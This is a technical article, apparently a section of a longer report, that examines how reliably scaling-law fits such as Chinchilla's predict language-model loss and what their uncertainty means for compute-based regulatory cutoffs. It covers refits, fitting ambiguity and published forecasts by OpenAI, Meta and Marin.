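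### What the correction does to a cutoff

At 20 tokens per parameter, a budget of 10^26 FLOP is enough to train a model of 913 billion parameters on 18.3 trillion tokens. The last row of this table shows the results of both formulas for those numbers, with the original parameters unrounded. The other rows repeat the calculation for smaller budgets.

| Compute (FLOP) | Loss, original parameters | Loss, refitted parameters |
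|---|---|---|
| 10^20 | 2.554 | 2.554 |
| 10^21 | 2.297 | 2.306 |
| 10^22 | 2.118 | 2.141 |
| 10^24 | 1.903 | 1.960 |
| 10^26 | 1.797 | 1.880 |

The two formulas agree to within the precision of the colour scale up to 10^21 FLOP, where most of the data lie. At 10^26 FLOP their predicted losses differ by 0.08, or about 4%, but the compute they predict for a given loss differs far more. A regulator who wants to cover models that reach a loss of 1.88 would set the cutoff at 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP using the original parameters and at 10^26 FLOP, 46 times higher, using the refitted ones. The 95% range from five invented runs with a known floor spans about the same factor.

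The original formula predicts a loss of 1.80 at 8.5 × 10^25 FLOP, but under the refitted formula no amount of compute reaches that target, because the predicted loss always stays above 1.817.

The refit is also too uncertain to determine where the cutoff belongs. Its floor has a standard error of 0.03, about half the excess loss it predicts at 10^26 FLOP. Besiroglu and colleagues also publish a fit that keeps the five outliers. They report that their main conclusions still hold in that fit, where the best ratio, for example, is 25.6 tokens per parameter. But the floor rises to 1.89, which means that no amount of compute would achieve a loss of 1.88 under that fit, and the predicted loss at 10^26 FLOP rises to about 1.94. Keeping five of the 245 runs therefore shifts the forecast by 0.06, nearly as much as the optimiser's failure did.

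### Why Kaplan's exponent was too high

Besiroglu and colleagues explained why one of Hoffmann's three methods disagreed with the other two. The larger disagreement, between Kaplan's exponent of 0.73 and Hoffmann's 0.50, had other causes.

Hoffmann and colleagues had blamed how Kaplan's team set the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the model's parameters. Developers usually lower it gradually over a run. Kaplan's team had used the same long schedule for every run, so the short runs ended before the rate had fallen much, and their losses came out too high.

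Porian and colleagues tested this explanation with more than 900 training runs of models with 5 million to 901 million parameters. They first reproduced Kaplan's procedure, then corrected one thing at a time. Each row of the table keeps the corrections above it, except that the last row goes back to a constant learning rate.

| Procedure | Exponent a | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Kaplan's, reproduced | 0.835 | 0.82 to 0.85 |
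| Count the last layer's compute | 0.706 | 0.69 to 0.72 |
| Shorten the warm-up | 0.602 | 0.59 to 0.62 |
| Match learning-rate decay to each run | 0.571 | 0.56 to 0.59 |
| Tune the optimiser for each size, no decay | 0.497 | 0.49 to 0.50 |

The starting value is above 0.73 because Kaplan's team got 0.73 by adjusting a measured value of 0.88 for batch size. When Porian and colleagues imitated that adjustment, they got 0.717.

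Kaplan's team left out the compute used by the last layer, which turns the model's internal state into a probability for each possible token. That layer accounts for about 10% of the total compute in the larger models but up to about 90% in the smallest, so leaving it out changes the slope of the curve.

Warm-up is the start of training, when developers raise the learning rate slowly to keep the model stable. Kaplan's warm-up lasted 3,000 updates, or about 1.6 billion tokens, for models of every size. That could be longer than the ideal run for a small model, so small models needed extra text to get past it. As a result, the best model size seemed to grow fast with compute, while the best amount of data seemed to grow hardly at all.

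Tuning mattered for a similar reason. Kaplan's batches held about half a million tokens, so a small model on a small budget got only a few hundred updates. Using smaller batches, and adjusting other settings to match, lowered the exponent to Hoffmann's value. Hoffmann's team had offered learning-rate decay as the explanation, but it made little difference.

All five fits in the table look excellent. The reproduction of Kaplan's procedure has an R² of 0.999, meaning the line accounts for 99.9% of the variation in the points, and its 95% interval is far from 0.5. Neither figure reveals a mistake, because the errors changed smoothly with model size, as the poor tuning did in the five-run example.

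The long warm-up and large batches raised the measured loss of small models, while the missing layer lowered their measured compute. Porian and colleagues found that these effects nearly cancelled, so the curve of loss against compute looked almost the same before and after all the corrections. A forecast of loss could therefore have been about right even though the same procedure gave a poor estimate of the best model size.

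Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, reached a similar conclusion mostly by algebra. Kaplan's team had left out of N the embedding parameters, which give each token in the vocabulary its own list of numbers. These are a negligible share of a large model but about half of one with 20 million parameters. Pearce and Song rewrote Hoffmann's fitted formula without the embeddings and simulated training runs at Kaplan's model sizes. The best model size no longer followed a power law in compute, but fitting one to the simulated points still gave exponents of 0.74 with the formula's original constants and 0.78 with the refitted ones. They also trained five tiny models and got an exponent of 0.49 when they counted every parameter and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings.

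Pearce and Song attribute nearly the whole gap to counting at small scale, while Porian and colleagues attribute less than half of it to counting. The estimates differ partly because Pearce and Song were explaining the adjusted 0.73 and Porian and colleagues the raw 0.88. Porian's experiments used about a thousand times as much compute as Pearce and Song's and tested warm-up directly, so their breakdown is the better guide to what happened in Kaplan's runs. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* has since reproduced the effect of embeddings with models only two layers deep.

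Pearce and Song also explain most of a gap that matters more for a cutoff, the one between Kaplan's and Hoffmann's exponents for loss against compute. Kaplan's exponent was 0.057, while Hoffmann's formula implies 0.155 with the original parameters or 0.178 with the refitted ones. The implied exponent falls to between 0.066 and 0.069 when the simulated data leave out embeddings, cover only Kaplan's model sizes and are fitted with a curve that has no floor.

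### What survived

Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* that developers can still rely on the advice. They found that the parameter counts in the Hoffmann paper don't match the model designs listed beside them. A standard formula gives counts that differ from the published ones for all 50 models, by 7.4% on average and 15.2% at most. They refitted the law with the published counts, the standard formula's counts and a third set from a modified formula. The best ratio stayed near 20 tokens per parameter in all three fits.

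The envelope method, the parabola method and the corrected formula now agree, and other results support them. Hoffmann and colleagues repeated the parabola method and got an exponent of 0.50 on a second collection of web text and 0.53 on computer code. Porian's corrected procedure, on different data, predicts a model size within 15% of Chinchilla's for the same compute budget.

A developer can also miss the best ratio of training tokens to parameters by a fair amount without needing much more compute. Besiroglu and colleagues find that at 10^26 FLOP and above, their refit is consistent with anything from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter. By the same formula, the best ratio at 10^26 FLOP is about 16, and a developer who chose 40 would need only 8% more compute to reach the same loss, while one who chose 4 would need 19% more. Following Kaplan's advice would take about 17 times as much compute,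 and perhaps more, since the formula fitted worst on the runs with the least text per parameter.

*Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) identifies systematic biases in the parabola method, which arise when the loss curve is asymmetric around its minimum or when the tested model sizes aren't centred on that minimum. Some of these biases change with scale, which alters the fitted exponent. The paper instead proposes fitting the whole formula, using ordinary linear regression to find the best E, A and B for each choice of α and β, so the computer has to search over only two numbers instead of five. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* argues that the formula itself has little theoretical support and often fits much worse than a small neural network trained to predict the losses.

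*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that the ratio of 20 tokens per parameter is best only for minimising training loss on a fixed budget. Developers often train a smaller model for much longer because it is cheaper to run. The 600-million-parameter model in the European Commission's worked examples is trained on 60,000 tokens per parameter.

A regulator setting a cutoff needs the level of the curve, and the defence of Chinchilla gives much less support for that. Schaeffer and colleagues also deliberately altered the parameter counts to test how the fit would change. Multiplying every count by the same number left the exponents almost unchanged. Adding or subtracting a constant of up to 40 million, the kind of error that comes from miscounting embeddings, moved α between 0.199 and 0.481 and the loss floor between 1.565 and 1.897. They describe the change in the floor as gentle,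 which is fair for choosing a model's size. But with a floor of 1.897, no amount of compute would reach a loss of 1.88, which the original formula predicted at 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP.

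## Scaling ladders that several curves fit equally well

Hoffmann's team published inaccurate parameters because their optimiser stopped too early. Even an optimiser that converges can mislead, because it returns one curve and doesn't show how many others match the runs almost as well. Mlodozeniec and Frei measured how far those other curves diverge at larger scales. On four published ladders, curves that matched the runs at least as well as the standard fit differed by a factor of 14 to 146 in the compute they predicted was needed to reach the same loss. A 146-fold range centred on the AI Act's figure of 10^25 FLOP would run from 8 × 10^23 to 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP.

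### The standard fitting procedure

Most developers who want a full formula for loss follow Hoffmann's formula method. For each run they subtract the logarithm of the measured loss from the logarithm of the predicted one. The result, z, is close to the percentage miss, so z = 0.01 means that the curve is about 1% too high. The Huber loss turns each miss into a penalty:

Huber(z) = z²/2 if |z| ≤ δ, and δ·(|z| − δ/2) if |z| > δ

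With the usual δ of 0.001, the penalty grows with the square of the miss up to 0.1% and in proportion to the miss beyond that, which limits the influence of outlying runs. The fitting loss is the average penalty over all the runs. It measures how well a curve matches the runs and is different from pretraining loss.

The optimiser then searches for the five numbers (E, A, α, B and β) that give the lowest fitting loss. Hoffmann's team ran it from 4,500 starting points, a grid of five or six values for each number. From each point, a local search reduces the loss until it can find no further improvement, and the procedure keeps the result with the lowest loss.

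The fitting loss has more than one local minimum, and which one a local search finds depends on where it starts. The search therefore doesn't show how much better an undiscovered fit might be. Adding starting points usually helps, but on the ladder for Meta's Llama 3 models, a grid of 32 points led to a better fit than a grid of 3,125, because the larger grid didn't include the smaller grid's points.

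The best valley can also be long and nearly flat. Raising the floor and steepening the exponent together barely changes the curve over the sizes in the ladder, as in the five-run example, but changes it greatly beyond them. The statistician Leo Breiman called this situation the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. Small details of the procedure, such as the grid spacing, can then determine which of many near-optimal fits a developer gets.

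### Ruling out whole regions at once

Mlodozeniec and Frei replace the local search with branch and bound, a method that examines whole regions of possible curves and discards any that can't contain the best one. The method needs a quick way to show that every curve in a region fits poorly.

They get this by rewriting the formula. For the version with compute as its only input, in base-10 terms, it becomes

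L = E + K·r^s

where K is the excess loss at the smallest run, s is the number of tenfold increases in compute since then, and r is the fraction of the excess that remains after each one. Increasing E, K or r never lowers the predicted loss at any run. If a region is a box, meaning a range for each of the three numbers, its lowest corner therefore gives the lowest prediction for every run and its highest corner gives the highest.

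Suppose the losses in the earlier five-run ladder lie exactly on the curve with floor 1.70, and a box contains the curves with E between 1.70 and 1.75 and both K and r between 0.80 and 0.85. At 10^21 FLOP, two tenfold increases above the smallest run, the lowest corner predicts 1.70 + 0.80 × 0.80² = 2.21 and the highest predicts 2.36. The measured loss was 2.125, so every curve in the box is at least 0.087 too high there. The algorithm calculates this minimum error for each of the other runs too, counting it as zero where the measured loss lies between the two corner predictions. The average of the penalties for these errors is a lower bound on the fitting loss of every curve in the box.

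The search begins with one box large enough to cover all plausible curves. It repeatedly takes the box with the smallest lower bound, cuts it in half along its widest side and calculates a bound for each half. It also tests the curves at the corners, records the best fit so far and discards any box whose lower bound is worse than that fit. The search ends when the best fit is within a chosen tolerance of the smallest remaining bound, which proves that no curve in the original box is better by more than the tolerance.

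A similar search gives a certified band, a range guaranteed to contain the forecasts of all near-optimal fits at a chosen scale. To find the top of the band, the algorithm starts with the box that allows the highest forecast. It discards boxes that can't contain a near-optimal fit and splits those that might. When the box with the highest forecast contains only fits that are near-optimal under a slightly looser tolerance, its top corner gives the upper end of the band. Starting with the lowest forecast instead gives the lower end.

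### Two forecasts from the same ten runs

The researchers demonstrated the method on ten invented runs between 10^17 and 10^21 FLOP. They generated the losses from two power laws joined at about 1.7 × 10^18 FLOP, where the exponent drops from 0.47 to 0.33, and added 2% random noise. They chose this shape so that several curves of the standard form would fit about equally well.

Local searches from two starting points produced two curves that fit the ladder almost equally well, with fitting losses that differ by less than 0.12%. Branch and bound proved that the better curve's fitting loss is within 0.02% of the minimum. At 3 × 10^23 FLOP, 300 times the compute of the largest run, the two curves differ by a factor of 74.6 in the compute they require for a given loss. At that scale, the certified band of predicted losses for all curves with a fitting loss within 1% of the minimum is 0.120 to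 0.239.

The band doesn't contain the correct loss. The joined power laws have no floor, and extending them to 3 × 10^23 FLOP gives a loss of about 0.045, less than half the bottom of the band. The band misses this value because the certificate covers only curves of the standard form, and every near-optimal curve of that form fits the bend in the data by including a floor.

A careful developer could have noticed a problem, because even the best fit missed by about 6% on average, although the noise was only 2%. Zhao and Ren recommend training with several seeds to measure the noise, and looking for trends in the residuals that can indicate a changing slope or floor. Neither check would detect a bend that starts at a scale above the largest run.

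### The four published ladders

A ladder invented to be ambiguous shows only that the problem can occur. Mlodozeniec and Frei also tested Chinchilla's and Llama 3's ladders, both recovered from published charts, and two more recent ones. Researchers at Apple built one, and Marin, an open project that trains language models, built the other, called Delphi.

| Ladder | Runs in the fit | Compute of the runs (FLOP) | 300 times the largest run (FLOP) |
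|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | 149 | 1.1 × 10^18 to 3.8 × 10^22 | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| Llama 3 | 133 | 6 × 10^18 to 10^22 | 3 × 10^24 |
| Chinchilla | 123 | 6 × 10^18 to 3 × 10^21 | 9 × 10^23 |
| Delphi | 81 | 3.3 × 10^18 to 3.6 × 10^20 | 1.1 × 10^23 |

For each ladder, they ran the standard procedure from 3,125 starting points and recorded the fitting loss. They then searched for other curves with an equal or lower loss and kept the two with the highest and lowest forecasts at 300 times the largest run, assuming 20 tokens per parameter. These pairs produced the 14-fold to 146-fold differences in compute.

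The widths of the bands reflect both poor optimisation and data that several curves fit about equally well. Branch and bound showed that the standard fits were between 2% and 180% above the minimum fitting loss. A fit 180% above the minimum has nearly three times the minimum loss, so on that ladder a better optimiser would rule out many of the curves that do at least as well as the standard fit. On a ladder where the standard fit is only 2% above the minimum, nearly all the disagreement comes from the data. The bands generally narrowed as the grid grew from 32 starting points to 3,125 and then 32,768, which confirms that poor optimisation contributes.

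Ordinary least squares gives a rough standard for how far a curve's error can exceed the minimum before the data count against it. The kind of 95% range used for the five-run ladder accepts curves whose squared error exceeds the minimum by up to a fraction t²/(n − p), for n runs and p fitted parameters. For these four ladders, that fraction is between 3% and 5%. The exact figure would differ for the Huber loss, but a fit 2% above the minimum is still plausible and one 180% above is not.

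For ten runs and three parameters, the same fraction is 80%, so the 1% tolerance in the invented example was very strict. Mlodozeniec and Frei treat the measured losses as exact, although each comes from a single run and would have been slightly different with another seed. A certified band therefore isn't a confidence interval and can be much narrower than one.

None of the four real ladders has a certified band yet. The method certified each end of the band for the invented ladder in under a minute, but that curve has three parameters. The real ladders need five, and the worst-case compute grows exponentially with the number of parameters. The method could certify the minimum fitting loss for the real ladders, but certifying forecasts at a tight enough tolerance would have taken more compute than was available. The extreme curves for those ladders therefore came from local search, which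 may have missed more extreme ones. The full ranges of forecasts from curves that match or beat the standard fit are thus at least as wide as the 14-fold to 146-fold ranges found. Nobody has shown how wide the range would be for curves within a few percent of the minimum loss, which is what a regulator would want to know.

A forecast can be accurate even when the band is wide. According to Marin's *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, the page that accompanies one of the Delphi models, the team published a forecast in advance for a run of 10^23 FLOP, about 300 times the largest in the fit, and it was within 0.2% of the final loss. On the refitted Chinchilla curve, a 0.2% error in loss at that scale corresponds to an error of only about 11% in compute. Marin had to choose one curve and chose well, but proving that it was the right choice required larger runs than those in the fit. Any rival curve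 that misses the loss at 10^23 FLOP by much more than the seed noise can now be rejected.

That suggests choosing new runs where the remaining curves make different predictions. *Spend Less, Fit Better* chooses runs on a similar principle, and its fits were often nearly as accurate as a fit to all the available runs while using about 10% of the training budget.

### What small runs can still tell

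Mlodozeniec and Frei found many curves that fitted one set of runs. Lourie and colleagues found a similar problem across repeated samples of 128 small runs, where the best fits had very different floors.

Lourie and colleagues are nevertheless more optimistic about small experiments than much of the field. Their laws, fitted to models of 4 to 34 million parameters, gave accurate forecasts for a model of 268 million. The larger model was eight times the size of the largest in the fit and used about 64 times the compute, because they increased the training text in proportion. Careful tuning made this possible, as did lowering the learning rate at the end of each run, which cut the squared error of the forecasts by 98%.

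Lourie and colleagues recommend using small runs to compare model designs and to spot problems before scaling up. Their test case is where to put normalisation layers, which keep the numbers inside a model within a stable range. The original design put them after each block of computation, while most later models put them before, and the field took nearly three years to settle the question. The team trained both versions at three sizes up to 134 million parameters. They checked whether the tuning had come close to the best settings, whether larger models were easier to tune, whether models with equal loss had similar task scores, and whether loss followed a power law.

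Placing the layers before each block made tuning easier and gave lower losses at the sizes tested, and the field eventually chose this design too. The original design looked better only in extrapolations that gave each design its own loss floor. The whole experiment used about as much compute as a few billion-parameter runs.

This use of small runs depends on keeping the training data fixed. Models trained on the same data to the same loss tend to have the same abilities, so the better design is the one that reaches a given loss with the least compute. This no longer holds when the data changes. A developer comparing two designs also needs to know only which is better, while a regulator needs to know how much compute it will take to reach a given loss, and small runs are a much worse guide to that.

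### Choices that papers don't report

Readers need the losses and the details of the fitting to check whether other curves fit a paper's results equally well. Most papers leave out at least some of this. *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025) surveyed 51 papers on scaling and found that 23 didn't describe how they fitted their curves and 15 didn't explain how they counted parameters or compute. Only 19 supplied analysis code, and 17 supplied model scores or the models themselves. Among papers that reported how many data points they fitted, the number ranged from four to several hundred and was mostly below 50.

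Most of the papers also reported no meaningful test of the fitted law. Li and colleagues found no consensus on how many orders of magnitude a law can safely be extrapolated. Only 13 of the papers included training a model with more than 2 billion parameters.

To see how much the missing details matter, they refitted three sets of runs: the reconstructed Chinchilla data, Porian's data, and their own models of 12 million to 1 billion parameters. On the Chinchilla data, when they started the optimiser only from Hoffmann's published parameters, it stayed close to them and gave almost exactly the published law, although a search from the full grid found a better fit. A researcher who started from the published parameters could easily have mistaken this for a successful replication.

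The choice of runs also influenced the result. When Li and colleagues kept only models trained on at most 18 tokens per parameter, the optimal ratio from the fitted law was below 18 for budgets above 10^22 FLOP, and when they kept only models with at least 22, it was above 22. Removing all models larger than about 100 million parameters also changed the optimal ratio substantially. Changing the error measure, for example from the Huber loss to squared error, generally mattered less, but the optimal amounts of data still varied widely.

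The two studies got different but compatible results on how to count parameters, because the choice can make little difference to a short forecast and a large difference to a long one. Lourie and colleagues tried six definitions and got a reasonable law from each, but they tested loss only at sizes near the data. Li and colleagues compared recommended model sizes far beyond the data. They found that leaving embeddings out of the count for Porian's models changed the law substantially, and more so at larger scales.

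### How large the errors usually are

*A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* (Choshen, Zhang and Andreas, 2025) provides the largest collection of evidence on how accurately scaling laws predict loss. It uses training records for 485 models from more than 40 families, which other teams had already trained, and fits over 1,000 scaling laws. It tests them by holding out the largest models in a family and predicting their loss from the smaller ones.

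Choshen and colleagues typically achieved an error of about 4% at best, compared with an average of 18% from assuming that the large model would do no better than the best small one. They consider 4% close to the practical limit, since retraining the same design with another seed can change the loss by up to 3.5%. They argue that even a forecast with a 20% error can help a developer choose between some designs, because the changes that researchers test often alter the loss by 4% to 50%.

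The same errors matter much more for a compute cutoff. On the refitted Chinchilla curve, reaching a loss 4% above the one predicted at 10^26 FLOP takes about 80 times less compute, and no amount of compute reaches a loss 4% below it. A single, carefully tuned ladder can have a far smaller error, as Delphi did. But a regulator who has to rely on whatever models developers have released is closer to Choshen's situation than to Marin's.

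Some of their advice would help both. They call five models "a safe bet" for a fit and find that several small models can be more useful than one large one, because a single unusual run can spoil a forecast. In the Pythia family, adding a larger model sometimes made the forecast worse, and leaving out one model at a time didn't reveal which one caused the problem. They also recommend using losses recorded during training as well as at the end, but excluding those from the first 10 billion tokens. Excluding these early losses reduced some errors for Pythia and Meta's OPT family from more than 15% to between 4% and 10%.

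Choshen and colleagues also tested whether a developer with very few runs could reuse part of the formula from another model family. They took A and α, which describe the effect of model size, from earlier work and fitted the rest. This predicted a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model to within 1% from records of 1-billion-parameter models. For the 175-billion-parameter OPT model, the error was 37% when the largest model in the fit had 8.7 billion parameters, 25% when it had 13 billion and 15% when it had 30 billion.

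Borrowing works well partly because the five fitted parameters vary together. Across families, three combinations of them account for 99.49% of the variation, and log A rises almost linearly with α. The researchers suggest that scaling laws may need fewer than five free parameters, in which case fewer curves would fit equally well. The pattern could also come partly from the fitting itself, since a fit that overestimates α will usually overestimate A to compensate. If so, a formula with fewer parameters would produce a narrower band without making the forecast more accurate.

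## Forecasts checked against the large run

Several developers have made a forecast from small runs, trained the large model and reported how close they came. These tests are the best evidence in favour of scaling fits. The most accurate forecast missed the final loss by 0.2%, although other curves fit the same small runs just as well. But each developer was predicting its own model, and a regulator would need to predict models built by others.

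### GPT-4

OpenAI published the best-known example in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). It fitted a power law in compute, plus a constant floor, to the losses of smaller models trained in the same way as GPT-4 but with up to 10,000 times less compute. It then used the curve to predict GPT-4's final loss on its own code, which it had kept out of the training data. OpenAI made the forecast shortly after the large run began, without using any results from it, and reported that the curve predicted the final loss "with high accuracy".

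The GPT-4 Technical Report plots GPT-4 close to the fitted line but doesn't quantify the forecast's accuracy. OpenAI did not disclose the model's size, training compute, data or the number of runs in the fit, and it gave no interval around the forecast. Outsiders therefore can't repeat the fit or find out how many other curves would have matched the same runs.

OpenAI also forecast a capability. HumanEval is a set of programming problems in Python, and a model's pass rate on a problem is the share of its attempts that work. For a group of problems, OpenAI fitted

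−average of log(pass rate) = α·C^(−k)

where C is training compute, and α and k are constants. The left side falls towards zero as the pass rates approach 100%. The extrapolation factor here was up to 1,000, and OpenAI registered its forecasts before training ended.

This formula fails if a pass rate is zero, because zero has no logarithm. OpenAI therefore used only problems that every model in the fit could solve at least once in many attempts. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. The report shows a close match for the third-easiest group. OpenAI says the forecasts for the other five were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group.

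The method worked for problems that small models could already solve occasionally. A regulator worried about dangerous abilities would care at least as much about problems that small models can't solve, and OpenAI had no forecast for those. The company acknowledged that some capabilities were still hard to predict. On one reasoning test, for example, larger models had done worse than smaller ones until GPT-4 reversed the trend.

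### Llama 3

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta used small training runs to make two forecasts for its largest Llama 3 model. Meta forecast the best model size for the large run's compute budget and the model's score on ARC Challenge, a multiple-choice science test. The small runs used between 6 × 10^18 and 10^22 FLOP, on models with 40 million to 16 billion parameters. The large run used 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, 3,800 times as much as the largest small run.

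Meta used Hoffmann's parabola method to choose the model size. It fitted the best number of training tokens as 0.29·C^0.53, where C is training compute in FLOP, and reported that the best design for the large run was 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens. Putting 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP into the printed formula gives only 10.5 trillion tokens, which would leave enough compute for about 600 billion parameters. An exponent of 0.538 would reproduce Meta's token count. This far from the data, lowering the exponent by 0.008 makes the recommended model about 50% larger.

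Meta's 405-billion-parameter model didn't test the forecast of the best model size, because Meta trained no other sizes with the same compute. Meta expected a modest error in size to do little harm, because the parabolas of loss against model size became flatter as compute grew. The Chinchilla refit also implies that such an error does little harm. Errors matter far more in forecasts of the compute needed to reach a given loss, and Llama 3's ladder of smaller training runs is one of the four that Mlodozeniec and Frei found ambiguous.

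Meta forecast the ARC Challenge score in two steps. It first fitted a straight line relating training compute to the probability, on a logarithmic scale, that a model gives to the correct answers. It then fitted an S-shaped curve relating that probability to the test score. The first step used only the small runs. The second also used Llama 2 models, the largest of which was trained with about a fiftieth of the new model's compute, so this step didn't have to extrapolate nearly as far.

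Meta called the forecast "quite accurate" and said it only slightly underestimated the final score, but gave no figure for the error. The test was also lenient, because the large model scored 96.9% on ARC Challenge after post-training and the S-shaped curve is nearly flat that close to the maximum. Even a large error in the first step would barely change the predicted score.

### Marin's public forecasts

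Marin's forecasts are easier to check because the project publishes its runs and predictions as it goes. For the Delphi ladder, Marin fitted its curve to the smaller runs and held back the runs at 10^21, 10^22 and 10^23 FLOP. The largest, with 25 billion parameters and 600 billion tokens, finished within 0.2% of the forecast.

*Meta Models* (Li and Liu, 2026) scored the forecasts for all seven larger runs. Marin's curve was off by 0.018 nats (natural-log units) on average, or about 0.7% of a loss of 2.5. The standard size-and-data formula, fitted to the same 81 small runs, was off by 0.149 nats, about eight times as much. Marin's curve probably did better partly because compute is its only input, which leaves fewer parameters to estimate.

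Marin also forecast task scores in two steps, much as Meta had. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) repeated the two-step forecast for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and found that small errors in the first step greatly changed the predicted score. When the researchers held back more of the large runs, the first step itself became inaccurate.

Marin's next large run trained a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. The model had 129 billion parameters, 16 billion of them active at a time, and training used 10^23 FLOP. The team registered a predicted loss of 2.252 before training (Liang 2026, *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run*), and the actual loss was slightly lower. Hall (2026), in *Marin 535B-A23B launch note*, puts the forecast's error at under 1%.

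Hall also reports a theoretical speedup of 6.7 times over the Delphi recipe. If this is the factor by which the new recipe reduces the compute needed to reach a given loss, it needs 1.5 × 10^22 FLOP to match a Delphi run of 10^23. Although the Delphi curve was accurate to within 0.2%, a cutoff based on it would have been nearly seven times too high for the same team's next model.

The project's largest test is a mixture-of-experts model with 535 billion parameters. While training was under way, Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) announced a public forecast of the model's final loss on Paloma, a standard collection of test texts. The ladder consisted of four models with 1.6 to 27.7 billion parameters, according to the Chinese news site Huxiu's *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (2026). Together they used about 1% of the 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP planned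 for the large run, so the forecast extrapolated compute by a factor of at least 100.

Li and Liu checked Marin's curve against 14 losses measured when the run was between 4% and 15% complete. The average error was 0.058 nats. Their own method, which applies a general-purpose model for predicting from tables of data, had an error of 0.022 nats, but it also used five earlier losses from the same run. Using only the ladder of small runs, its error was 0.079 nats. This suggests that a few measurements from the start of a large run can be more useful to a regulator than a better curve fitted to the small runs.

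These early losses are only a weak test of a forecast for the end of training. Dial (2026), in *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B*, reports that the run finished pretraining on November 5. During the run, the team changed the mix of training data and twice increased the length of text the model handles at once. Unless the ladder went through the same changes, any difference between the final loss and the forecast reflects those changes as well as the accuracy of the curve.

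### From loss error to compute error

Researchers outside the large laboratories have run similar tests. *Predict before you train* (2026) fitted the size-and-data formula to models of particle-physics data, using 136 combinations of model size and compute. It then predicted the losses of five models trained later, with up to 113 times the compute of the largest model in the fit. The average error was 0.26% and the worst was 0.66%. *InfoLaw* (2026) predicted losses for language models with up to 7 billion parameters and for new mixtures of training data. Its average error was 0.15% and its worst was 0.96%.

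*Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) had less success. It fitted a curve to models with 14 and 30 million parameters and used it to predict results for models 2 to 20 times larger, many of them trained repeatedly on the same text. The typical error was about 8%, although the paper concludes that its law "transfers cleanly". Readers need a numerical error to judge a forecast, not just a description like this one or OpenAI's "high accuracy".

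A compute cutoff set from these forecasts would have a much larger error than these percentages. The last column below shows how much compute would have to change to shift the loss by the error in each row. Every row uses the refitted Chinchilla curve at 10^23 FLOP, with 20 tokens per parameter. Each project's own curve would give a somewhat different answer.

| Forecast | Basis of the fit | Extrapolation factor | Error in loss | Equivalent error in compute |
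|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest Delphi run, Marin's curve | 81 runs | about 300 | 0.2% | 1.1-fold |
| Seven Delphi runs, Marin's curve | 81 runs | up to 333 | 0.018 nats | 1.6-fold |
| Seven Delphi runs, standard formula | 81 runs | up to 333 | 0.149 nats | 19-fold or more |
| 535-billion-parameter model, early losses | 4 runs | at least 15 by the last check | 0.058 nats | 4- to 6-fold |
| *Predict before you train* | 136 combinations | up to 113 | 0.26% | 1.15-fold |
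| *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* | two model sizes | 2 to 20 in model size | 8% | 25-fold or more |

The forecasts in the first two rows are far better than the 45-fold range from five invented runs. A developer with a ladder like Delphi could estimate to within a factor of two how much compute its own model would need to reach a given loss.

The same percentage error in loss is equivalent to a larger error in compute at larger scales. An error of 0.2%, like that of the largest Delphi run, is equivalent to 25% in compute at 10^25 FLOP and 40% at 10^26. GPT-4's loss could have been 1% off the line without looking wrong on a chart. An error of that size is equivalent to a factor of 1.7 in compute at 10^23 FLOP, about 3 at 10^25, and 4 to 7 at 10^26, depending on its direction.

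### Why these forecasts succeed

The accurate forecasts come from developers who changed as little as possible between the small runs and the large one. All the Delphi models use the same architecture, the same way of splitting text into tokens and the same mixture of web text, code and mathematics, so the fit only has to capture the effect of scale.

Marin uses rules to adjust the settings that have to change with scale. For example, it multiplies the learning rate by (T₀/T)^0.3, where T is the number of training tokens and T₀ is a reference value of 2.5 billion. For the largest run, with 600 billion tokens, this correction alone cuts the learning rate to about a fifth. A fixed rate would probably have suited some sizes better than others and bent the curve, as poor tuning did in Kaplan's early experiments.

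Finding good settings takes many more runs than the fit. Li and Liu describe a Delphi tuning sweep of 3,737 runs, which varied seven settings of the training algorithm across 24 combinations of model width, batch size and training length. Delphi therefore does not show that 81 runs are enough for an accurate forecast.

*Scaling with Collapse* gives more direct evidence that tuning matters. The paper compared how loss falls during training in models of different sizes. After a simple rescaling, the curves coincided, but only when the settings were optimal for the amount of training data. A developer can check a run against the shared curve, since a run that departs from it probably has a problem.

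Developers also use forecasts to find faults in training. OpenAI built GPT-4's training system to behave predictably across scales because tuning such a large model directly was impractical. Marin's ladder for the 535-billion-parameter model exposed abnormal gradients, the values used to adjust a model's parameters, and Huxiu reports that the team changed the training objective to prevent a failure. When a developer fixes whatever pushes a run off the curve, the forecast becomes partly a target, and the final result matches it more closely than it would have without intervention.

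### Which forecasts reach the public

Developers have little reason to publish a forecast that failed. A company may also test several formulas or measures of performance and show only the best. Meta illustrated its method with a single benchmark, and OpenAI charted one group of coding problems out of six, although it disclosed the disappointing result for the easiest group.

With dozens of teams making forecasts, a single very accurate one would be weak evidence, because some could be that close by luck. Choshen and colleagues found that forecasts of other teams' models were typically off by about 4% at best. If errors follow a bell curve with that average size, roughly one forecast in 30 will land within 0.2% by chance, and roughly one in six within 1%.

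Marin's record is harder to attribute to luck. The team registered forecasts for two different recipes at 10^23 FLOP and came within 1% both times, and its average error on the seven Delphi runs was also below 1%. OpenAI registered its HumanEval forecasts too, but published them only with the results. It wrote in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* that it hoped registering forecasts before large runs would become a common goal. Marin has gone further by publishing its forecasts before the outcome is known, so a failure would have been visible.

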